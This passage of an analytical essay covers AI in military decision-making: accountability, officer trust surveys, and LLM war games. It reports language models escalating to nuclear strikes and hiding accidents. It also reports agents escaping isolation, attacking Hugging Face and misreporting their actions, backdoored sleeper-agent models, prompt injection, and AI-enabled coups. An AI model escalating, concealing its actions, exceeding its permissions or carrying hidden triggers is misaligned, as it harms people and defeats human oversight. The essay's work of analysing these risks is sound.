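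Accepting responsibility in advance works better for some penalties than for others. Carrington's resignation shows that people already accept that a minister can lose office without being personally guilty, but courts in most legal systems are rightly reluctant to imprison someone for an outcome she neither intended nor could have prevented. A minister can therefore promise to resign if the system fails, but agreeing in advance to take responsibility would not make her guilty of murder.

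Others reply that responsibility can be shared, and that human organisations already have gaps like the one Sparrow describes. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators blamed human mistakes and equipment failures. The US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none of them, which many of the victims' families found hard to accept.

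Sparrow concedes that nobody may be fairly responsible for some deaths in war. He objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, whereas human armies cause them by accident. Kunduz makes this distinction look less clear than he suggests, but it also supports him in one respect. Investigators could interview the crew and find out what each person had known, and the military could reprimand those who had been careless. If software had made most of the decisions, investigators would have had fewer people to question.

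*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle and that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. His middle ground, where a machine is independent enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be blamed, is questionable. If software isn't really making choices, the people who deployed it seem as responsible as they would be for any other dangerous equipment. Child soldiers suggest that the middle ground exists, but we also heavily blame the adults who recruit them.

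Refusing to use AI can also be irresponsible. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that leaders must keep the moral burden of decisions to use force, but adds that the dilemma "cuts both ways" if AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. This is a good reason to use AI as an adviser but a much weaker reason to let it decide, because a leader can usually take good advice and still make the decision.

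The replies show that a government can always find someone to blame, but not that this person had a real chance to prevent the harm. Without that chance, the threat of blame won't improve the next decision.

### Why penalties work on generals and not on software

Political scientists explain this effect of blame with principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to do what it wants. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies the theory to the United States, with civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. Feaver argues that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience.

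The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that a general, as the agent of civilian leaders, can "work" or "shirk". A shirking general may be extremely busy, but he is doing what he prefers rather than what the civilians asked for. Civilians tend to monitor him less closely when doing so is more burdensome.

In its simplest form, the agent complies when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from shirking

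Suppose a general would gain 10 units of satisfaction from quietly widening a bombing campaign and lose 40 if dismissed for it. He complies if the chance of detection is above 25%. An AI system has no career, pension or liberty to lose, so its penalty is zero. For the system, "gain" means only how strongly its training favours an action other than the one its operators ordered.

| Agent | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain from shirking | Result |
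|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, watched closely | 50% | 40 | 20 | 10 | Complies |
| General, watched loosely | 20% | 40 | 8 | 10 | Shirks |
| AI system, watched closely | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Shirks |
| AI system, watched perfectly | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Shirks |
| AI system, better designed | 20% | 0 | 0 | −1 | Complies |

Even perfect detection doesn't deter the AI system, because the probability of detection is multiplied by zero. Its developers can design it to favour the ordered action, which the negative gain in the last row represents. Civilians can also monitor it, but only to catch a bad action before it takes effect or to correct the system afterwards. If a system departs from its instructions in 20 of 1,000 orders and reviewers stop 90% of those departures in time, two still get through. If a better design cuts the departures to five, the expected number that get through falls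 to one in every 2,000 orders. That rate may be tolerable for supply convoys, but even one departure could be too many for orders that start wars.

Software can record everything it receives and produces, a level of monitoring few generals would accept. This makes problems easier to detect, although even a complete log may not show why the system chose one plan over another. Penalties still work on the people who build and use the system, and those people can improve its design or monitoring. For example, a government can cancel a developer's contract or dismiss an officer who switched off a safeguard.

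Feaver's account leaves out some of the reasons officers obey. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds on it by adding each armed service's culture. Many officers would follow a lawful order they disliked even if nobody was watching, because they believe in civilian control. A developer might try to train something similar into an AI system, but this would be another form of design, and civilians would need to know whether it had worked.

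Penalties on humans are also less certain than the formula suggests. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber 2012) examines two American generals whose insubordination was hardly in doubt. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Colin Powell helped defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and he kept his post as the country's top officer until his term ended. The insubordination was detected in both cases, so the expected penalty also depends on whether a president is willing to accept the political damage of punishing a popular general.

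### What officers want to keep

Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep machines out of command. In Samuel Huntington's account, civilians let officers run military operations as they see fit, and in return officers stay out of politics. A machine that plans campaigns threatens the autonomy officers get from this bargain. A minister with such a system might no longer need the general staff to say what is possible, and a general who can't explain or change the plan has lost much of what makes her a commander. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), based on interviews and research, identified legal accountability as one of the main problems in bringing AI into British battlefield command, and suggested that AI would probably reshape military identity too.

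In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States draws its future generals and admirals. In his experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), some officers read about AI for tactical decisions and others about AI for strategic ones, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a scenario that specified neither. All the officers rated their trust and support from one to five.

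Strategic AI under machine oversight did worst, with trust 18.8% lower and support 18.3% lower than in the comparison group. Trust in strategic AI fell less under human oversight, by 10.5%. But support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than in the comparison group, even though officers didn't trust it to the same degree. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept technology they have doubts about.

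A second experiment, which Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports, varied nine features of an AI system at once. Each officer rated nine randomly generated systems, and Lushenko converted the trust scores to a scale from zero to one. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which describes what appears to be the same survey, gives a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. The main effects were:

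- Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control.
- The highest level of precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision.
- International regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. American regulation did almost as well, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.
- The highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

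Officers care about control, but those in this survey cared far more about civilian deaths. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so autonomy moved the average officer's response by about a third of a step, and civilian deaths moved it by more than a whole step.

Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI also trusted it more, by 0.14, though this result is statistically weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, officers want human authority over the machine partly so that they aren't the only ones held responsible for what it does.

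Officers trusted AI under a mixture of human and machine control more than manually operated AI, so they don't seem to have been simply protecting jobs. If they had only wanted to keep machines out, they would presumably have trusted the manual version most. Younger people may be less concerned about keeping control. When Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023, they were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI, including less accurate AI.

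These surveys are weaker evidence about strategic authority than their titles suggest. Neither war-college sample represents the whole US military. The scenario in the second experiment described a new technology that the Army uses in a large war, not advice on whether to start one. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, but officers in the first experiment distinguished between them. The first experiment is therefore better evidence on strategic decisions. Its fairly modest finding is that officers trusted strategic AI less, even when humans supervised it.

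### A war that began in three minutes

Suppose a fleet is patrolling near a rival's coast during a crisis. An AI system reports that missile batteries on shore are about to fire and recommends destroying them first. The defence minister has three minutes to decide, and she approves the strike. The batteries were only taking part in an exercise. The rival retaliates, and thousands of people die in the war that follows.

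A criminal court would struggle to convict anyone. The pilots attacked military targets, so they committed no war crime for which the minister could be held responsible, and her honest belief that an attack was coming would probably defeat a charge of aggression. The state would still have to answer for the decision under international law. In an article on the standard of care, Deeks argues that a state resorting to force must act in good faith and be objectively reasonable, including when it relies on AI. A government that gave its minister three minutes to decide and no second source of information would find it hard to defend that procedure as reasonable.

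In three minutes, the minister could have read about 700 words. She could have refused, but if the threat had been real, hundreds of sailors might have died. She should probably resign, as Carrington did, because she accepted an office that carries this risk. Prison would be much harder to justify, for the reason Sparrow gives. She had formal control over the strike but no way to check the claim it depended on.

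A harsher penalty wouldn't have improved her decision either. If one alarm in ten is false and she can't tell which, the threat of prison for a mistaken strike will make her refuse to strike more often, on true alarms as well as false ones. Automation bias may push her the other way, but neither pressure helps her tell true alarms from false ones.

The people who could have prevented the war had months to do it. They decided that three minutes was enough, accepted the system's rate of false alarms, and stationed the fleet so close to the coast that the minister had no time to call anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends that military doctrine state where AI informs or speeds up decisions, and that commanders remain responsible. In this case, the head of government and the chief of the armed forces should sign the procedure,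 along with the test results and the shortest time a minister will get. Penalties can influence them because they can ask for more tests or move the ships. Each new head of government should have to sign again, because otherwise the person responsible may have retired years before the alarm sounds.

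## Can the judgement of these systems be trusted in a crisis?

A leader who signs a procedure along with its test results needs to know what such tests can show. For strategic decisions, most of the public evidence comes from war games in which language models play national leaders. The models have often escalated in these games, but it is much less clear how well this predicts the advice they would give in a real crisis.

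### The first experiments

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, which suggested that an AI adviser might recommend aggression. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Developers have replaced all of these models several times since.

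*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested what models choose to attack in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 made the decisions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose to attack civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. The average score for simulated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer.

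Drinkall concludes that a ministry choosing a model also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. But he tested the versions anyone can use and doesn't claim to predict how military versions would behave. Scale AI's Defense Llama, for example, a version of Llama 3 adapted for tasks such as drafting military plans, might choose more or fewer civilian targets than the public model.

### How Payne's nuclear game worked

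Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

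On every turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing what the other was choosing:

1. Assess the crisis, including how well each side keeps its word.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intended action, which Payne calls the signal.
4. Choose the real action, which could differ from the signal.

The models picked their actions from a 30-step escalation ladder that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. For scoring, Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target, but the models saw only written descriptions of the steps. The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

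Payne also added random accidents. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps higher than the model intended, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

### What the models chose

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three points on the ladder.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
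|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, which may overstate it, because threats against cities rank above a limited strike on the escalation ladder. A model that threatened a city without firing a nuclear weapon therefore seems to count as having used one.

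The percentages also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, but it had chosen a final warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both choices to full-scale war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full-scale war, but he clearly states in the main text that it didn't. Gemini chose full-scale war once, on the fourth turn of a game.

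No model ever made a concession, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The ladder had eight conciliatory options, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model picked any of them in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes. Although the models were prompted to consider disclosing their accidents, none ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

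Deadlines reversed the results. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, two countries competed for mineral deposits, all of which would go to whichever country held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won.

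Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is usually restrained because human raters rewarded answers that seemed harmless during its training, and that a deadline can override this restraint. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Whatever the cause, a ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

### How much the game explains

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The model that took the higher step usually gained territory, so a model that made a concession would normally lose ground, and it had no way to trade one concession for another. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede, which makes the complete absence of concessions less surprising. Still, a real adviser would also work towards written goals, and the officials who wrote them could easily reward winning and forget to reward peace.

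The prompts also encouraged the models to use nuclear weapons. The prompt for one scenario said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. All three full-scale nuclear wars happened in these two scenarios.

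Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate. GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight deadline games but only one of the four without. Weaker opposition can't fully explain its better results with deadlines, because against Claude alone it lost three games without a deadline and won three with one. A cleaner experiment would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

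If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. The reversal is therefore probably real, but twenty-one games are too few to show how large it is. An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros also offers some support. It covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal, in which OpenAI's models cooperated even with hostile opponents, while Google's exploited cooperative ones.

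All three companies have since released newer models, so Payne's percentages don't describe current systems. But a similar pattern appeared in the earlier study, which used older models, so the problem may persist in the newer ones too.

People escalate in war games too. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game, ended in a massive nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. But Reid Pauly studied declassified American games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether people would have done better under his rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but the models they used are now very old.

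A government therefore can't use the games to estimate how likely an AI adviser is to recommend nuclear war. The games are better evidence that models differ, and that the same model can make a completely different recommendation when officials describe a crisis differently.

### The case for AI advice

Human leaders already misjudge their rivals badly. In 1982, Argentina's military rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the Falkland Islands. An AI adviser could have written out the British view of the crisis in minutes. It would not have tired as the crisis went on, and it would have had no career to lose by contradicting a general.

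An AI adviser can be useful without being better than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a team of officials misreads a rival in 20% of crises, and an AI system does too. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of crises, and at least one will be right in the rest. If the system is wrong in half of the cases where the officials are wrong, both will be wrong in 10%. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they are likely to share some of the officials' mistakes.

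Payne's games offer some evidence that this kind of advice could help a frightened cabinet. On a ladder more than 1,000 points long, 66% of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. In one game, Claude read in its prompt that a nuclear attack was imminent. It wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their original positions.

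But the models also made familiar human errors. They mistook their rivals' accidents for deliberate aggression, and 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In another game, Claude described a dangerous spiral in which each side's escalation drove the other's, then chose multiple nuclear strikes on the same turn.

These examples suggest using AI to criticise a plan rather than to choose one. Officials could ask it what a rival might fear, or which piece of intelligence would matter most if it were wrong, and then decide for themselves. They would still have to read the answers critically, which people under time pressure often fail to do.

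### Why strategic judgement is hard to test

Engineers can use thousands of labelled photographs to test software that recognises tanks, because each photograph either contains a tank or doesn't. Strategic advice is harder to test because, as Drinkall notes, a decision in a conflict rarely has a single right answer, and nobody can rerun history to see what different advice would have led to. Testers can more easily look for clear violations, such as a recommendation to bomb a hospital, but a system that avoids them may still give terrible advice about whether to go to war.

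There are also very few real cases to test a model on. Nuclear-armed states have faced each other in perhaps a dozen serious crises since 1945, including the Cuban crisis of 1962 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. Historians have written so much about the famous ones that a model's training data almost certainly includes how they ended. A good answer about Cuba may therefore show only that the model can reproduce what it was trained on.

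An adversary that knows which model a government consults could also adapt, by buying access to the same model or a similar one and finding out which moves it treats as bluffs. Something similar happened by chance in Payne's tournament, where GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Gemini therefore twice expected it to hold back, and lost both games to large nuclear attacks. Gemini was fooled because it had read the record correctly, and a government could build up such a record on purpose.

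A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in one. Countries called Alpha and Beta make a test easy to recognise. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is, but if it treats the test as a game with nothing at stake, they may make it look more dangerous.

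One partial solution is to run the system alongside a real staff for months, without letting anyone act on its advice, and compare its recommendations with what officials decided. The system would then face realistic information and real uncertainty. But most of those months would pass without a crisis, so the test would mainly show how the system performs on ordinary days.

### How many tests would be enough

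Even if testers solved all of these problems, so that every trial was realistic and independent and everyone agreed on what counted as a failure, they would still need a lot of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

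According to the statistical rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The last column of the table assumes that officials consult the system 50 times during a crisis.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Chance of at least one failure in 50 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Below 1 in 7 | Could be over 99% |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | Up to 39% |
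| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Up to 5% |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Up to 0.5% |

If a system failed once, testers would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

Computers can play 30,000 simulated crises by running day and night, but judging them is much harder. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words in 21 games, so 30,000 games of that length would produce over a billion words, which would take one person nearly 40 years to read full-time. Testers could use another AI system as the judge, but they would then have to test that system too.

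The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten small variations of each, they have 300 trials. But if the system tends to handle all ten versions of a scenario the same way, these count as only about 30 independent trials, enough to show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. Strictly, testers also have to restart the count when developers replace the model. To reach 30,000 trials within Pete Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models, they would have to judge 1,000 trials a day.

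Nobody has tested a president on 30,000 crises either, and voters and legislators accept far weaker evidence about human judgement. However, a president's advisers have different backgrounds and may notice each other's mistakes, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A flaw that testers miss could therefore cause mistakes on the same day at every headquarters that uses the model.

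Tests are therefore better at ruling a system out than at approving it. Payne needed a few games to show that GPT-5.2's restraint was unreliable, but no practical number could have shown that the model was safe.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Testing also needs people who don't depend on the programme they are judging. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has this role. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

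*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, and had recovered to only 45 by January 2026. The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although staff cuts were not the only reason. Legis1's summary of the audit says the remaining officers took on extra programmes, some outside their expertise. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

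Members of both chambers of Congress objected. The House Appropriations Committee wanted Hegseth to explain the cuts, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*. House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for operational testing in fiscal year 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to ArcaMax. The negotiators also warned that the office was losing staff just as the Pentagon was trying to produce and field weapons at an unprecedented rate.

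The administration then requested $112.4 million for fiscal year 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to the Department of War's official budget document, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). In June 2026 a draft bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) added back $15 million, which would still leave the budget 62% lower than the year before.

The same month, in its draft defence policy bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed giving the office the added duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This is the kind of testing that strategic advice most needs, but an office with a third of its former budget would struggle to do it well.

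The cut was still a proposal in late summer. Defense One reported in August that Senate appropriators had not released their version of the bill. In July, JED's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) said that most experts expected Congress to pass stopgap funding to last until after the November elections. Stopgap funding usually continues the previous year's spending, so it would delay the cut without cancelling it.

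Restoring the office's funding might not be enough to get an AI adviser tested, because the office's clearest legal duties concern major weapon programmes. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee other kinds of programmes, including classified ones, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for them. A system that advises a president on war would almost certainly be classified, and the Pentagon might buy it as a software subscription that nobody regards as a weapon.

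## Would the system obey, and whom?

A well-funded test office could find out a fair amount about how good a system's advice is. A government that lets the system act also needs to know whose instructions it will follow. Suppose an AI system runs a naval blockade, and a tanker approaches that the defence minister wants to let through. Control could fail in four ways:

- The system fires on the tanker because its training gave it an aim nobody intended, such as stopping as many ships as possible.
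- It fires because a rival has tampered with it.
- It stops issuing orders because its supplier has changed or withdrawn the model.
- It lets the tanker pass, as ordered, and next month it obeys just as promptly when the head of government tells it to blockade a rebellious city at home.

People often call all of these "loss of control", but their remedies differ, and some conflict. A perfectly obedient system would never fire on a ship for reasons of its own, but it would do nothing to protect the city.

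### Aims nobody gave it

Misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or operators did not intend, can arise without malice. Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks. This strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, including steps the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. An agent may learn to push past obstacles, including those put there on purpose, such as a closed network.

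In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The testing organisation METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* notes that some agents refused to take part.

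Other incidents include a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and attempts on websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A ship's captain can start a war in less time, so a delay that may be tolerable in a laboratory could be too long in military use.

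On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model went beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform and did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance that ability with staying within limits. Armed forces face a harsher version of this trade-off. They have little use for a system that gives up whenever an enemy jams a radio link, but a system that works around every obstacle might also work around an order to hold fire.

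The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead anyway because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

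None of these agents was a military system, and the reports don't describe any of them pursuing a political aim. The incidents also seem rare. Lebanon 24 reports that one laboratory found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. But if each of GenAI.mil's two million weekly users gave an agent one task a week, that rate would produce about 85 incidents a week. Most would presumably be trivial, since office work gives an agent fewer reasons to break rules than a hacking test does.

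OpenAI's research agents had reduced safeguards, but this is only partly reassuring because armed forces may also want models with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss cyberattacks can't help plan one. Developers also train military and civilian models in much the same way.

The best reply is to restrict what a system can reach, so that less depends on whether it obeys. A model that can only print text for a minister can't sink a tanker. Homeland Security News Wire recommends giving agents no access to an organisation's systems until they pass a "stand-down drill", which checks that a whole team of agents stops when told to. This is good advice for systems that act, but it helps less with an adviser, where the most important fault is a false report. A minister who asks whether the system checked a second radar needs a true answer, and restricting access won't ensure that.

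OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it to behave better, so the problem may shrink. For now, a government would need a very good reason to trust the technology more than OpenAI does. The company has written that it does not believe the industry "has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### A model that a rival has altered

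A rival could slip false examples into the data a developer trains on, or alter the finished model on a supplier's computers. The rival could also plant instructions in documents the system will later read, a technique called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

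Testers are unlikely to find such a trigger by luck. If it is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible sequences, and 30,000 random trials would have about three chances in a trillion of hitting the right one. A long record of clean tests is therefore weak protection against an enemy who can choose when the system fails.

No state is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in another country's military language model, though such a case would be hard to recognise. In October 2026, three US agencies published a voluntary guide to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. The definition excludes backdoors and prompt injection. Lebanon 24 reports a security company's objection that investigators often can't tell these attacks from control incidents while they are happening.

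That difference could determine whether a government in a crisis goes to war. If the blockade system sinks the tanker by itself, the government has caused a terrible accident, but if a rival made it happen, the rival has committed a hostile act. Players in RAND's exercise about a cyberattack on Los Angeles faced a similar uncertainty, and it pushed them towards the more aggressive options.

Armed forces have long experience of protecting secret equipment. They can cut a model off from outside networks, limit who may change it, and compare its answers with those of a model from another company. These precautions work fairly well against someone trying to alter the model but less well against prompt injection, because a model that advises on intelligence has to read intercepted messages and foreign news, some of which the rival writes.

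Rivals deceive and recruit human officers too, but a bribed officer can corrupt only the work that passes across her desk.

### What the supplier can still change

In 2023 Elon Musk said he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. No AI was involved, but the case shows how a company can limit a military operation by declining to provide a service.

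*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists five ways an AI supplier can gain this kind of influence, even without bad intentions. The supplier can build refusals into the model or write restrictions into its terms, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An update can change what the model recommends. The supplier can suspend access, or gain bargaining power from being able to. It may hold the only records that explain why the model refused a request. Finally, officers may gradually adapt their habits to what the main supplier's model does well.

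A supplier may also have good reason to switch a model off. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. If a similar pause covered a model that an armed force relied on, commanders would have to do without it, perhaps during a campaign, or keep using a system its maker considered unsafe.

Customers may not hear about a problem promptly either. AI companies often disclosed the 2026 incidents weeks or months late, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, which relays a Reuters report. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is developing protocols for companies to report such incidents to the government.

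Wei and Shu propose making every model replaceable. The state would own the software that sends questions to the models, applies limits, keeps the records and requires a person's approval before anything happens. The models would supply only analysis. Wei and Shu would consider this successful if a mission could continue after one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

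This is sensible, though Wei and Shu argue for the design without building or testing it. Replacing a model is also harder than replacing an engine part. Payne's war games suggest that models from different companies behave very differently in the same kind of crisis, so a commander who changed supplier mid-crisis would get a model with unfamiliar faults. To avoid that, an armed force would have to test a second model as thoroughly as the first and train its staff on both.

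### How obedient machines could help a coup

In their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about systems that obey the wrong person too well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can seize a state alone. A coup needs soldiers to hold buildings, officials to run ministries and technicians to keep communications working.
2. These people can refuse, which protects the constitution even when the law has failed.
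3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. A small group that controlled such AI could therefore take power without their consent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could insist that military systems be loyal to him personally. A developer could hide a loyalty to itself in systems that the armed forces later adopt, in effect planting a domestic backdoor. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion.

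South Korea provides recent evidence that reluctant subordinates matter. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

A hypothetical example shows how much people's reluctance could protect against a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 key people, each with a 90% chance of going along, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient machines take over 15 of the jobs, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to about 59%. Real conspirators influence one another and choose people they trust, so these figures are only illustrative.

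The weakest premise is that AI could do these people's work. No army has robots that could occupy a capital, and people still run the power stations and data centres that the AI would need. Opponents of the coup might also have capable AI. The plotters would have to trust systems that other people could no longer easily check, and if those systems were misaligned, they might end up in control instead of the plotters.

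However, a leader who wanted to avoid objections could gain a lot from replacing only some of the people. The Army cell used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with about 20. Nobody designed the cell to prevent objections, but it had far fewer members who could object to an order or tell a journalist about it.

### An unlawful order

A president who has lost an election might order his military staff to draw up plans for surrounding the legislature with troops before it can confirm the result.

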